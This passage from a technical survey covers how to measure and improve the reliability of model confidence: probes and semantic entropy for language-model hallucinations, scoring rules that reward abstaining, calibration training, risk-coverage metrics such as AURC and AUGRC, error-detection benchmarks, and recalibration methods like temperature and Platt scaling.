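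All these versions multiply the cost of an answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a cheaper Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. It is usually a logistic regression trained on graded answers, much like the second models that learn to find a classifier's errors. Its score is 1/(1 + exp(−θ·φ)), where φ is the vector of activations and θ is the vector of learned weights. A probe needs no additional samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, and what it learns about errors on one topic may not apply to another.

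Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor called P(IK), for "I know". They fine-tuned the model with an extra output to estimate, before it wrote any answer, how likely it was to answer the question correctly. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) also helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't in mathematics, story completion and programming, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source.

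Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) contained at least some information specific to the model, beyond how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models that were about equally capable but had different training data. Each model's P(IK) predicted that model's successes somewhat better than it predicted the other model's successes.

Simple probes have so far transferred poorly to new topics. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the last layer's activations. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when trained on questions from a different data set. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics but 0.53 on five other tasks. One trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA itself and 0.53 on other tasks.

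Damani and colleagues tried a more powerful classifier, a complete second copy of the model fine-tuned to detect errors, but its AUROC fell from 0.78 on mathematics to 0.55 on the other tasks. These results come from one small model, and activations from an earlier layer might transfer better. Even so, an auditor should test a probe on labelled cases from a new topic before using it there.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Semantic entropy can be computed without knowing the right answers, so the probes can learn from unlabelled questions, and once trained they need no repeated sampling. But like semantic entropy itself, they cannot detect mistakes that the model makes consistently.

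### Why models guess

Part of the overconfidence has a statistical cause. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. They use the model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate, apart from correction terms that are often small.

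A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance on it. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. That share estimates how many birthdays the training text leaves out altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model will get at least about 20% wrong.

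*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of this argument. "Calibrated" here means that the probabilities of the model's text closely match those of the training text, not that the model's stated confidence is accurate. Later training can change what the model writes, for example by teaching it to write "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are not inevitable.

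Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right gets p points on average, and "I don't know" gets none, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

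They propose that each question should state a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should then answer, for an expected 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a 60% chance, it should decline, because it would expect to lose 0.6. This resembles the way an auditor can derive a threshold for withholding predictions from the cost of errors, except that the model itself makes the decision.

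*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Ranking by accuracy favours o4-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt for both models stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

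This supports the claim that accuracy scores reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores, because nobody retrained a model under different grading to compare.

### Agreement in four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple agreement check on four frontier models, again with SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer otherwise.

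The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers without and with the check. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published scores, since a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers. The AUROC is estimated from these rounded percentages. For a check with two outcomes, it equals (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of right answers that pass and b is the share of wrong answers that pass.

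| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 0.63 |

Two samples were enough to remove about two thirds of the errors in the first three models, but this also removed some right answers. In Claude Opus 4.5, however, two thirds of the errors passed the check, possibly because the model had already declined about a third of the questions, which may have removed many of the errors that vary from run to run. So for at least some models, a substantial share of the errors in practice are consistent mistakes, which semantic entropy cannot detect. The test used each model's default settings, so it isn't a controlled comparison between them.

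Kalai and colleagues also ran the models with the scoring stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a threshold of 75% means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

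Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state such a threshold when they ask a question. An auditor can still use the test to check whether a model's decisions to answer are calibrated, even if the model never states its confidence.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibrated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

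a − (q − a)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, and that reward is p². For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, but only 0.40 if it states 1. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

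Some penalties for bad probabilities, such as the logarithmic penalty, lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score at most 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, one with this reward and one with a reward for correct answers alone. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from some of the questions. The table also includes the fine-tuned second model, here trained to detect errors on HotpotQA. The new tasks are six sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

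| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, combined reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Second model trained to detect errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

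Accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower with the combined reward (62.1%) than with the other reward (63.0%). On new tasks, the ranking of answers remained good, but the probabilities were still off by 21 points on average. An auditor with labelled cases from the new task could correct some of this error with a separate calibration step.

The results were weaker when the training questions came from mathematics. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other tasks. Starting the training with 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on the other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

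Damani and colleagues also found a sign of overconfidence that an auditor can check for without knowing the right answers. They asked each question several times and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. A model that gives 0.8 to 1932 on one run and 0.7 to 1933 on another is overconfident whatever the true date. With the combined reward, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but still tended to exceed 1 on new tasks.

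### Whether longer reasoning helps

Calibration improves somewhat when the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. In the model trained with the combined reward, leaving out this analysis raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on new tasks. It also shortened the average response on HotpotQA from 249 to 113 tokens. In the model rewarded only for right answers, adding the analysis lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

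The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning about the question itself makes a model's confidence more reliable. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhiting Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models were overconfident and could become more so with deeper reasoning, though introspection could improve their calibration. They also cite AbstentionBench, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining to answer questions. Longer reasoning can uncover a mistake, but it can also add reasons to believe a wrong answer. An auditor should therefore compare short and long reasoning on the same labelled questions instead of assuming that longer reasoning makes confidence more trustworthy.

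### Confidence in agents that take many steps

An agent's later steps rely on the results of earlier ones, so its chance of completing a task can be much lower than its chance of getting any single step right. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, the agent completes the task only 67% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and no later step repairs them. Small calibration errors also compound. If the agent states 99% confidence at each of these steps but is right 97% of the time, the product of its stated confidences is 82%, while its true chance of success is 54%.

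Multiplying the step confidences can also make the result too low, because an agent may notice an error and correct it. More importantly, a step's confidence is usually calculated as if the earlier steps were correct. Suppose an agent copies a price from the wrong column of a table and then makes 18 correct calculations with it. Each calculation may have a high P(True) because it follows from the previous steps, but the final figure is wrong. Repeating the last calculation ten times would give the same wrong figure each time, so the semantic entropy would be 0.

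*Reliability Scales Inversely* claims in its subtitle that hallucinations "snowball faster in bigger language models". If so, a more capable model could need more checking of its early steps. Whether or not this holds for agents, the auditor should rerun the task from the beginning and compare the final results, since an early mistake may not recur. Each rerun takes as much computation as the original, and the comparison still misses a mistake that every run repeats. Some mistakes are easier to catch where they occur, for instance by having a program check the copied price against the table.

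To calibrate an agent's confidence, the auditor has to compare it with the outcome of the whole task, not only with whether each step looked right. Each task has only one outcome, so a log of 1,000 steps from 20-step tasks contains only 50 outcomes. If 90% of the tasks succeeded, only 5 of the outcomes are failures.

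## Comparing scores by how well they find errors

An auditor can compare scores on the same labelled cases. For each score, she sorts the cases, accepts them from the top down, and records the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Plotting this error rate (the "risk") against the share of cases accepted (the "coverage") gives a risk-coverage curve.

### Error rate against acceptance rate

If the auditor accepts only the high band, the acceptance rate is 60% of the 1,000 audit cases and the error rate is 12/600, or 2%. Adding the middle band raises the error rate to 50/900, or 5.6%, and accepting every case raises it to 10%. Cases within a band have the same score, so the auditor accepts them in random order. The curve between these points shows the average result.

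A perfect ordering would put all 900 right answers ahead of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers would stay at 0% until 90% of the answers had been accepted, then rise to 10% as the last 100 were added.

Suppose a second score, B, sorts the same classifier's answers differently. Its top 600 cases contain 4 errors, the next 300 contain 64, and the last 100 contain 32. The last two rows of the table give areas under two versions of the curve.

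| | Original score | Score B | Perfect ordering | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at 60% accepted | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 10% |
| Error rate at 90% accepted | 5.6% | 7.6% | 0% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| AUGRC | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The original score and B have the same AUROC because each puts the right answer first in 74,600 of the 90,000 pairs. But B is better for a system that accepts 60% of its inputs, while the original is better for one that accepts 90%. An auditor who already knows the acceptance rate should therefore compare the scores' error rates at that rate, and use summary measures such as AUROC when no threshold has been chosen yet.

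### What the area under the curve measures

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate over all acceptance rates. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a classifier that is right 70% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right 90% of the time, even though it makes three times as many errors.

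Two years later, three of the four authors helped write *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to errors with very high scores. If the case with the highest score is an error, it makes up the whole accepted set when the system accepts one case, half of the set when the system accepts two, and so on. With N cases, an error with the r-th highest score adds (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N)/N to the area.

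Their replacement, AUGRC (the area under the *generalized* risk-coverage curve), divides the accepted errors by the number of *all* cases. For the audit set, this gives 1.2% when 60% of cases are accepted, 5% at 90% and 10% at 100%. The next table compares how much one error among 1,000 cases adds to each area.

| Place of the error | Added to AURC, in thousandths | Added to AUGRC, in thousandths |
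|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 100th | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 500th | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 900th | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If one of the 12 errors in the high band were ranked first overall instead of at a random place in the band, the AURC would rise from 0.032 to 0.038, but the AUGRC would hardly change.

The same thing happened on real data when Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One method had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking, but AURC gave the other a better score because a few of the first method's 446 errors were very confident. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify the effect of labelling mistakes.

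AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For the audit set this is 0.171 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.0204. In other words, averaged over all acceptance rates, about 20 of every 1,000 inputs would receive a wrong answer that the system did not withhold. The value is also the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is an error and has the higher score. (The paper's wording counts an error in either position, which would give twice this value.)

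For a single classifier, a is fixed, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank scores in the same order. Someone auditing a finished model can therefore compare scores using AUROC alone.

The heavy weight on confident errors in AURC is sometimes appropriate. If a system accepts only its safest tenth of inputs, those are the errors that matter. But few systems reject 90% of their inputs, and AURC weights such low acceptance rates as much as high ones. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range when some acceptance rates are known not to matter.

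### Methods that change the classifier

Some methods change the classifier as well as the score, for example by adding dropout or using a different training loss. Each of these methods is tested on the errors its own classifier makes, and it can get a higher AUROC by making that classifier worse.

Suppose a new training method makes the classifier get 50 more answers wrong, all from the high band, but gives these 50 the lowest scores of all. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The AUROC still rises from 0.83 to 0.88, because the new errors are easy to find. The AUGRC gets worse, from 0.020 to 0.026.

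ConfidNet, the network that estimates the probability of the true class, benefited from a milder version of this effect. Its inventors reported that it had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the softmax probability averaged over dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but averaging over dropout runs also made the classifier more accurate. Once they took the accuracy gain into account, dropout had the lower AURC on both data sets (5.2 against 5.3 thousandths on CIFAR-10, and 67 against 73 on CIFAR-100).

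In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem and prefer AUROC. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve may be lower even if its score is no better at finding errors.

Both positions are right, but for different purposes. Someone choosing a complete system should care about how few errors reach the user, whether the classifier avoids them or the score catches them. Someone studying the score alone should keep the classifier fixed or, if that is impossible, report accuracy and AUROC separately alongside the AUGRC. Accuracy alone is not a substitute for the AUGRC, because higher accuracy does not always come with a lower AUGRC. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which compares ways of training networks to withstand attacks, found no reliable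 link between higher accuracy under attack and a lower AUGRC.

### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to correct three problems in earlier research. Separate research communities had tested their methods with different measures and against different competitors, so no one had compared similar methods directly. They had also tested on a narrow range of inputs, usually either ordinary test images or images of entirely new classes. And many researchers who set out to detect a classifier's errors had instead tested whether a score detected outliers.

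Outliers and errors overlap only partly. A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label a kind of ape absent from its training data and mislabel an ordinary bear. A test of outlier detection rewards a score for flagging the ape and not flagging the bear, but both decisions are wrong for someone who wants correct labels. A score could perfectly separate ordinary images from pictures of house numbers and still miss every error on the ordinary images.

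FD-Shifts uses six main data sets: animals photographed by camera traps, tissue slides from several hospitals, a collection of everyday objects and animals, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of shift:

- new varieties of known classes, such as unseen breeds
- 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths
- images of new classes, either related to the task or entirely foreign to it

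Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores, testing 12 on convolutional networks and 9 on a vision transformer. The scores included softmax, entropy, the largest logit, several scores based on 50 dropout runs, ConfidNet, and two other methods that learn a confidence during training. They also tested the transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for each class, relative to their usual spread. Most results are averages over five training runs.

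The table gives some CIFAR-100 results as AURC in thousandths, where lower is better. The new classes come from TinyImageNet, a separate photograph collection.

| Network and score | Ordinary images | New varieties | Corrupted images | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 70 | 230 | 289 | 321 |
| Convolutional, softmax averaged over dropout | 67 | 217 | 269 | 318 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 73 | 232 | 290 | 285 |
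| Convolutional, largest logit | 88 | 233 | 312 | 270 |
| Transformer, softmax | 14 | 70 | 69 | 255 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 21 | 158 | 83 | 222 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat plain softmax across a realistic range of inputs. A softmax score, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. Scores designed to detect outliers did well mainly on foreign images, but not consistently. When the foreign images were house numbers, for example, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than softmax (470 against 456).

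The conclusion holds on average, but there are exceptions. On the tissue slides, ConfidNet had about half the AURC of plain softmax on ordinary images (5.0 against 10.1) and did better on the shifted ones (132 against 143). On the camera trap photographs, it did far worse than softmax (143 against 62). An auditor can't assume a method that worked on one data set will work on another.

Measures meant to separate model uncertainty from noise in the outcome did not behave as intended either. Disagreement between dropout runs should have performed best on shifted images, where model uncertainty is highest, but it showed no advantage there.

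Rounding may have made the softmax baseline too weak in earlier comparisons. When one logit is much larger than the others, the computer stores the softmax probability as exactly 1, so all such predictions are tied. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of softmax from 0.86 to 0.95. A new score could therefore have appeared to beat softmax by 0.09 without finding any error that softmax computed with 64-bit numbers would miss.

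When Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark with AUGRC in place of AURC, the three best scores changed on five of the six data sets. They were comparing measures rather than methods, so their result doesn't overturn the conclusion about softmax, but it makes the exact order of the leading scores less trustworthy.

### Benchmarks since then

In the medical benchmark, published the same year, Bernhardt and colleagues also found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax. They tested nine scores, including dropout, the Laplace approximation, deep ensembles, the trust score and ConfidNet, on six data sets covering colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Some of the scores were known to improve calibration or outlier detection, but these improvements did not necessarily carry over to finding errors on ordinary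 images. The evidence is weaker for some data sets than for others. Only 156 of the 780 breast ultrasound images were for testing, so there can have been few errors to find.

Results for image classifiers had changed little by October 2026. Shin and Kim compared softmax with 18 other existing scores on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, under 77 kinds of shift. They also tested their own method, CANARY, which combines the softmax probability with a distance to training cases of the predicted class. CANARY measures this distance after removing the main directions in which the network's features vary, because those directions mostly repeat information that softmax already captures. The table gives average AUROCs for three networks.

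| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Best of the 18 others | 0.8514 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Only one of the 18 beat softmax on any of these networks, and by 0.0002. CANARY improved on softmax by 0.001 to 0.009, with larger gains where softmax was weaker. In 385 combinations of network and shift, its AUROC never fell more than 0.0002 below softmax's. The gains are small, Shin and Kim report them for their own method, and 75 of the 77 shifts are artificial corruptions. Still, the results suggest that distances are more useful as an addition to softmax than as a replacement.

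The ranking of scores can reverse on other data. On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the nearest decision boundary did better than softmax by about 0.01 on both networks that Shin and Kim tried. On ImageNet, the same score was as much as 0.066 below softmax under one shift. Kalita and Singh tested consistency scores on clean images and found that they did worse than softmax in every group of models.

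The clearest exception so far comes from models that match images with text. *ViLU* (2025) reports that learned error detectors beat a softmax-type score on the predictions of CLIP, one such model, over 13 data sets. The paper's own method did best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result is a reason not to apply the conclusion about softmax to every type of model.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

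Even the best score in these benchmarks is far from a perfect ordering. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the gap at each acceptance rate. If a classifier has accuracy a and the system accepts a share c of its predictions, a perfect ordering gives an accuracy of 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The gap is this accuracy minus the accuracy achieved. For the audit set, the gap is 2 percentage points when the system accepts 60% of predictions and 5.6 points when it accepts 90%.

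The average gap over all acceptance rates equals the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering, here 0.032 − 0.005 = 0.027. Traub and colleagues point out that this "excess AURC" still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although many papers report it as a pure measure of ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap that adds up contributions from five sources:

- noise in the outcome, which makes some errors unpredictable
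- limits of the model, which make it wrong where a better model would be right
- ranking errors, where a less reliable prediction gets a higher score than a more reliable one
- chance, because the auditor measures the gap on a finite sample
- practical problems such as incomplete training and distribution shift

The contributions of the five causes overlap, so an auditor cannot use the bound to divide errors among them. But the bound does explain why a perfect ordering is the wrong target. Achieving one would require predicting the outcome of every case, which is impossible for errors that come from noise.

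Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking whether a better score is possible by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts errors on new cases better than the existing score does, the existing score has ranking error that could be removed. If it doesn't, the existing score may be near the best possible, or the second model may be too weak.

Rescaling can't close the gap, because the curve doesn't change when the cases stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this for three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which can reorder cases only slightly, improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap with excess AURC, so some of that improvement may come from the ensembles' higher accuracy rather than a better ranking.

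### Whether a difference is real

A new score may beat an old one only because of which cases happened to be in the audit set. The AUROC of 0.83 in the running example is based on 100 errors and has a standard error of about 0.021, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.87.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the ten retrained classifiers improve on the original score. She uses their disagreement to split the high and low bands and arranges the cases in five groups:

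| Group | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| High band, versions agree | 580 | 8 |
| Middle band | 300 | 38 |
| High band, versions disagree | 20 | 4 |
| Low band, versions agree | 50 | 15 |
| Low band, versions disagree | 50 | 35 |

This order has an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.829 for the original. The new value lies well inside the old one's interval, but that comparison is too pessimistic. Both scores rank the same cases, so an unusually hard audit set would lower both. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

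1. Draw a bootstrap sample of 1,000 cases from the audit set, keeping each case's two scores and its right-or-wrong mark together.
2. Compute the AUROC of both scores on the drawn cases and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is an interval for the true difference.

The AUROC gain of 0.022 has a standard error of about 0.012 by the usual formula for paired AUROCs, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.05. The refits contain information, since error rates of 70% and 30% within the low band are too far apart to be due to chance. But three quarters of the gain comes from moving 20 high-band cases down the order, and only 4 of those are errors. The auditor also chose the order of the five groups after seeing their error rates, which favours the new score. She should repeat the comparison on fresh cases before spending compute on refits.

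A gain of 0.01 would be smaller than its standard error here. For the gain to be twice its standard error, she would need about six times as many errors, or about 6,000 labelled cases at the same error rate. She would need fewer if the two scores put the cases in nearly the same order.

The bootstrap has to follow the structure of the data. If the audit set contains several images of each patient, the auditor should resample patients instead of images. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses cross-validation, so its scores come from several separately trained models, and the same value may mean different things for different models. The paper therefore computes AURC and AUGRC within each fold and takes the folds into account when drawing bootstrap samples. It also does not use test performance to choose its main uncertainty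 score, which avoids selecting a score that did best by chance.

That kind of luck becomes likely when many scores are compared. Thirteen scores make 78 pairs, and if all were equally good, about four pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level. Traub and colleagues used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. But they applied their significance tests to 500 bootstrap samples as if these were separate observations. Drawing more bootstrap samples adds no new cases, yet it can make almost any difference look significant in such a test. The paired bootstrap interval doesn't have this problem, because extra repetitions only make its endpoints more precise.

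## Turning a score into a probability

A score can rank predictions well without measuring how likely each one is to be right. To get a probability, an auditor uses labelled cases to fit a function that converts each score into the expected share of correct predictions at that score. This is called recalibration, and it doesn't change the classifier.

### Four ways to recalibrate

| Method | What it fits | Effect on the ranking |
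|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number, T, that divides all logits | none with two classes, but can change the order when there are more |
| Platt scaling | two numbers, the slope and intercept of a logistic curve | none, if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never falls as the score rises | creates ties but never reverses an order |
| Histogram binning | one accuracy per bin | creates ties, and can reverse the order of bins |

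Temperature scaling needs the classifier's logits or class probabilities. The other three methods accept any reliability score, including a trust score.

Platt scaling computes the probability as 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), where z is the score. If the score is a stated confidence p, the auditor first converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). The auditor then chooses the a and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. In the running example, the stated confidences of 99%, 95% and 80% were all too high. With a = 1.22 and b = −1.69, Platt scaling turns them into 98%, 87% and 50%, which match the observed accuracies unusually well for a fit with two parameters.

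Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the logits from (5, 2, 0) to (2.5, 1, 0). Their exponentials are now 12.2, 2.7 and 1, so the maximum softmax probability falls from 0.95 to 12.2/15.9, or 0.77. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

With two classes, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. If the running example had two classes, the best temperature would be about 1.4, and the three confidences would become 0.96, 0.89 and 0.73. Confidence in the low band would still be far too high, because with b = 0 only an infinite temperature can turn 0.80 into 0.50.

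With more than two classes, temperature scaling depends on all the class probabilities and can change how predictions rank by confidence. The logits (5, 1.4, 1.4) give a higher maximum probability than (5, 2, 0), 0.948 against 0.946, but at T = 2 their maximum is lower, 0.752 against 0.766. The effect can be large when a model is very overconfident. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the median stated confidence for one type of decision was 0.999. After temperature scaling, the middle 80% of these decisions had confidences between 0.41 and 0.93. The Platt curve for the same decisions, with a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, turns every stated 0.999 into 0.78.

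Histogram binning gives each case the accuracy of its bin as its probability, so every bin needs enough cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten per bin. But with ten cases and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, so a bin of higher scores can easily get a lower probability than the bin below it.

Isotonic regression chooses the steps from the data. Suppose five cases, in order of rising score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but that it overfits more easily. For example, it gives a probability of exactly 1 to every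 case that scores above the highest-scoring error. If the 12 errors in the high band lie at random places among its 600 cases, about 45 cases on average will get a probability of 1, although nothing justifies that certainty.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

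ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. With the three bands as bins, the ECE in the running example is the average gap of 5.9 points from the first section:

0.6 × |0.98 − 0.99| + 0.3 × |0.873 − 0.95| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.006 + 0.023 + 0.030 = 0.059.

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. After temperature scaling, the example's ECE is 0.038 with three bins but 0.018 with all 1,000 cases in one bin, because confidence is slightly too low in the high band and too high elsewhere.

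Small bins inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every case a confidence close to 90%. If the auditor divides 1,000 cases into 15 bins of equal size, the ECE will be about 0.03 on average. With 100 bins of ten cases, it will be about 0.07. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins.

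The accuracy measured in a single bin is uncertain too. The low band's 50% accuracy comes from 100 cases, so its standard error is 5 points and its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. That interval excludes the stated 80% but includes both 45% and 55%. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 low-band cases, or 24,000 audit cases in all.

ECE also ignores ranking, so a system that states 90% for all 1,000 cases still has an ECE of zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, therefore measures how much each method lowers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Each method only transforms the classifier's probabilities, which can't add information about the outcome, so any improvement must come from better calibration. In the running example, the stated confidences have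 a Brier score of 0.081. Replacing them with the bands' accuracies lowers it to 0.070, but stating 90% for every case raises it to 0.090.

### Which method to choose

Temperature scaling became the standard method for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large networks were badly overconfident. They suggested this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which gives every class its own combination of all the logits, had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

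Berta and colleagues have since compared calibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of models and data sets, mostly tabular data, with some images. Smooth functions did better than binning. With two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on the log-odds and two close relatives, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. With more classes, structured matrix scaling did best. It has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but limits them with penalties that depend on the number of cases and classes. So matrix scaling failed in 2017 because of overfitting, and a single temperature is not always enough.

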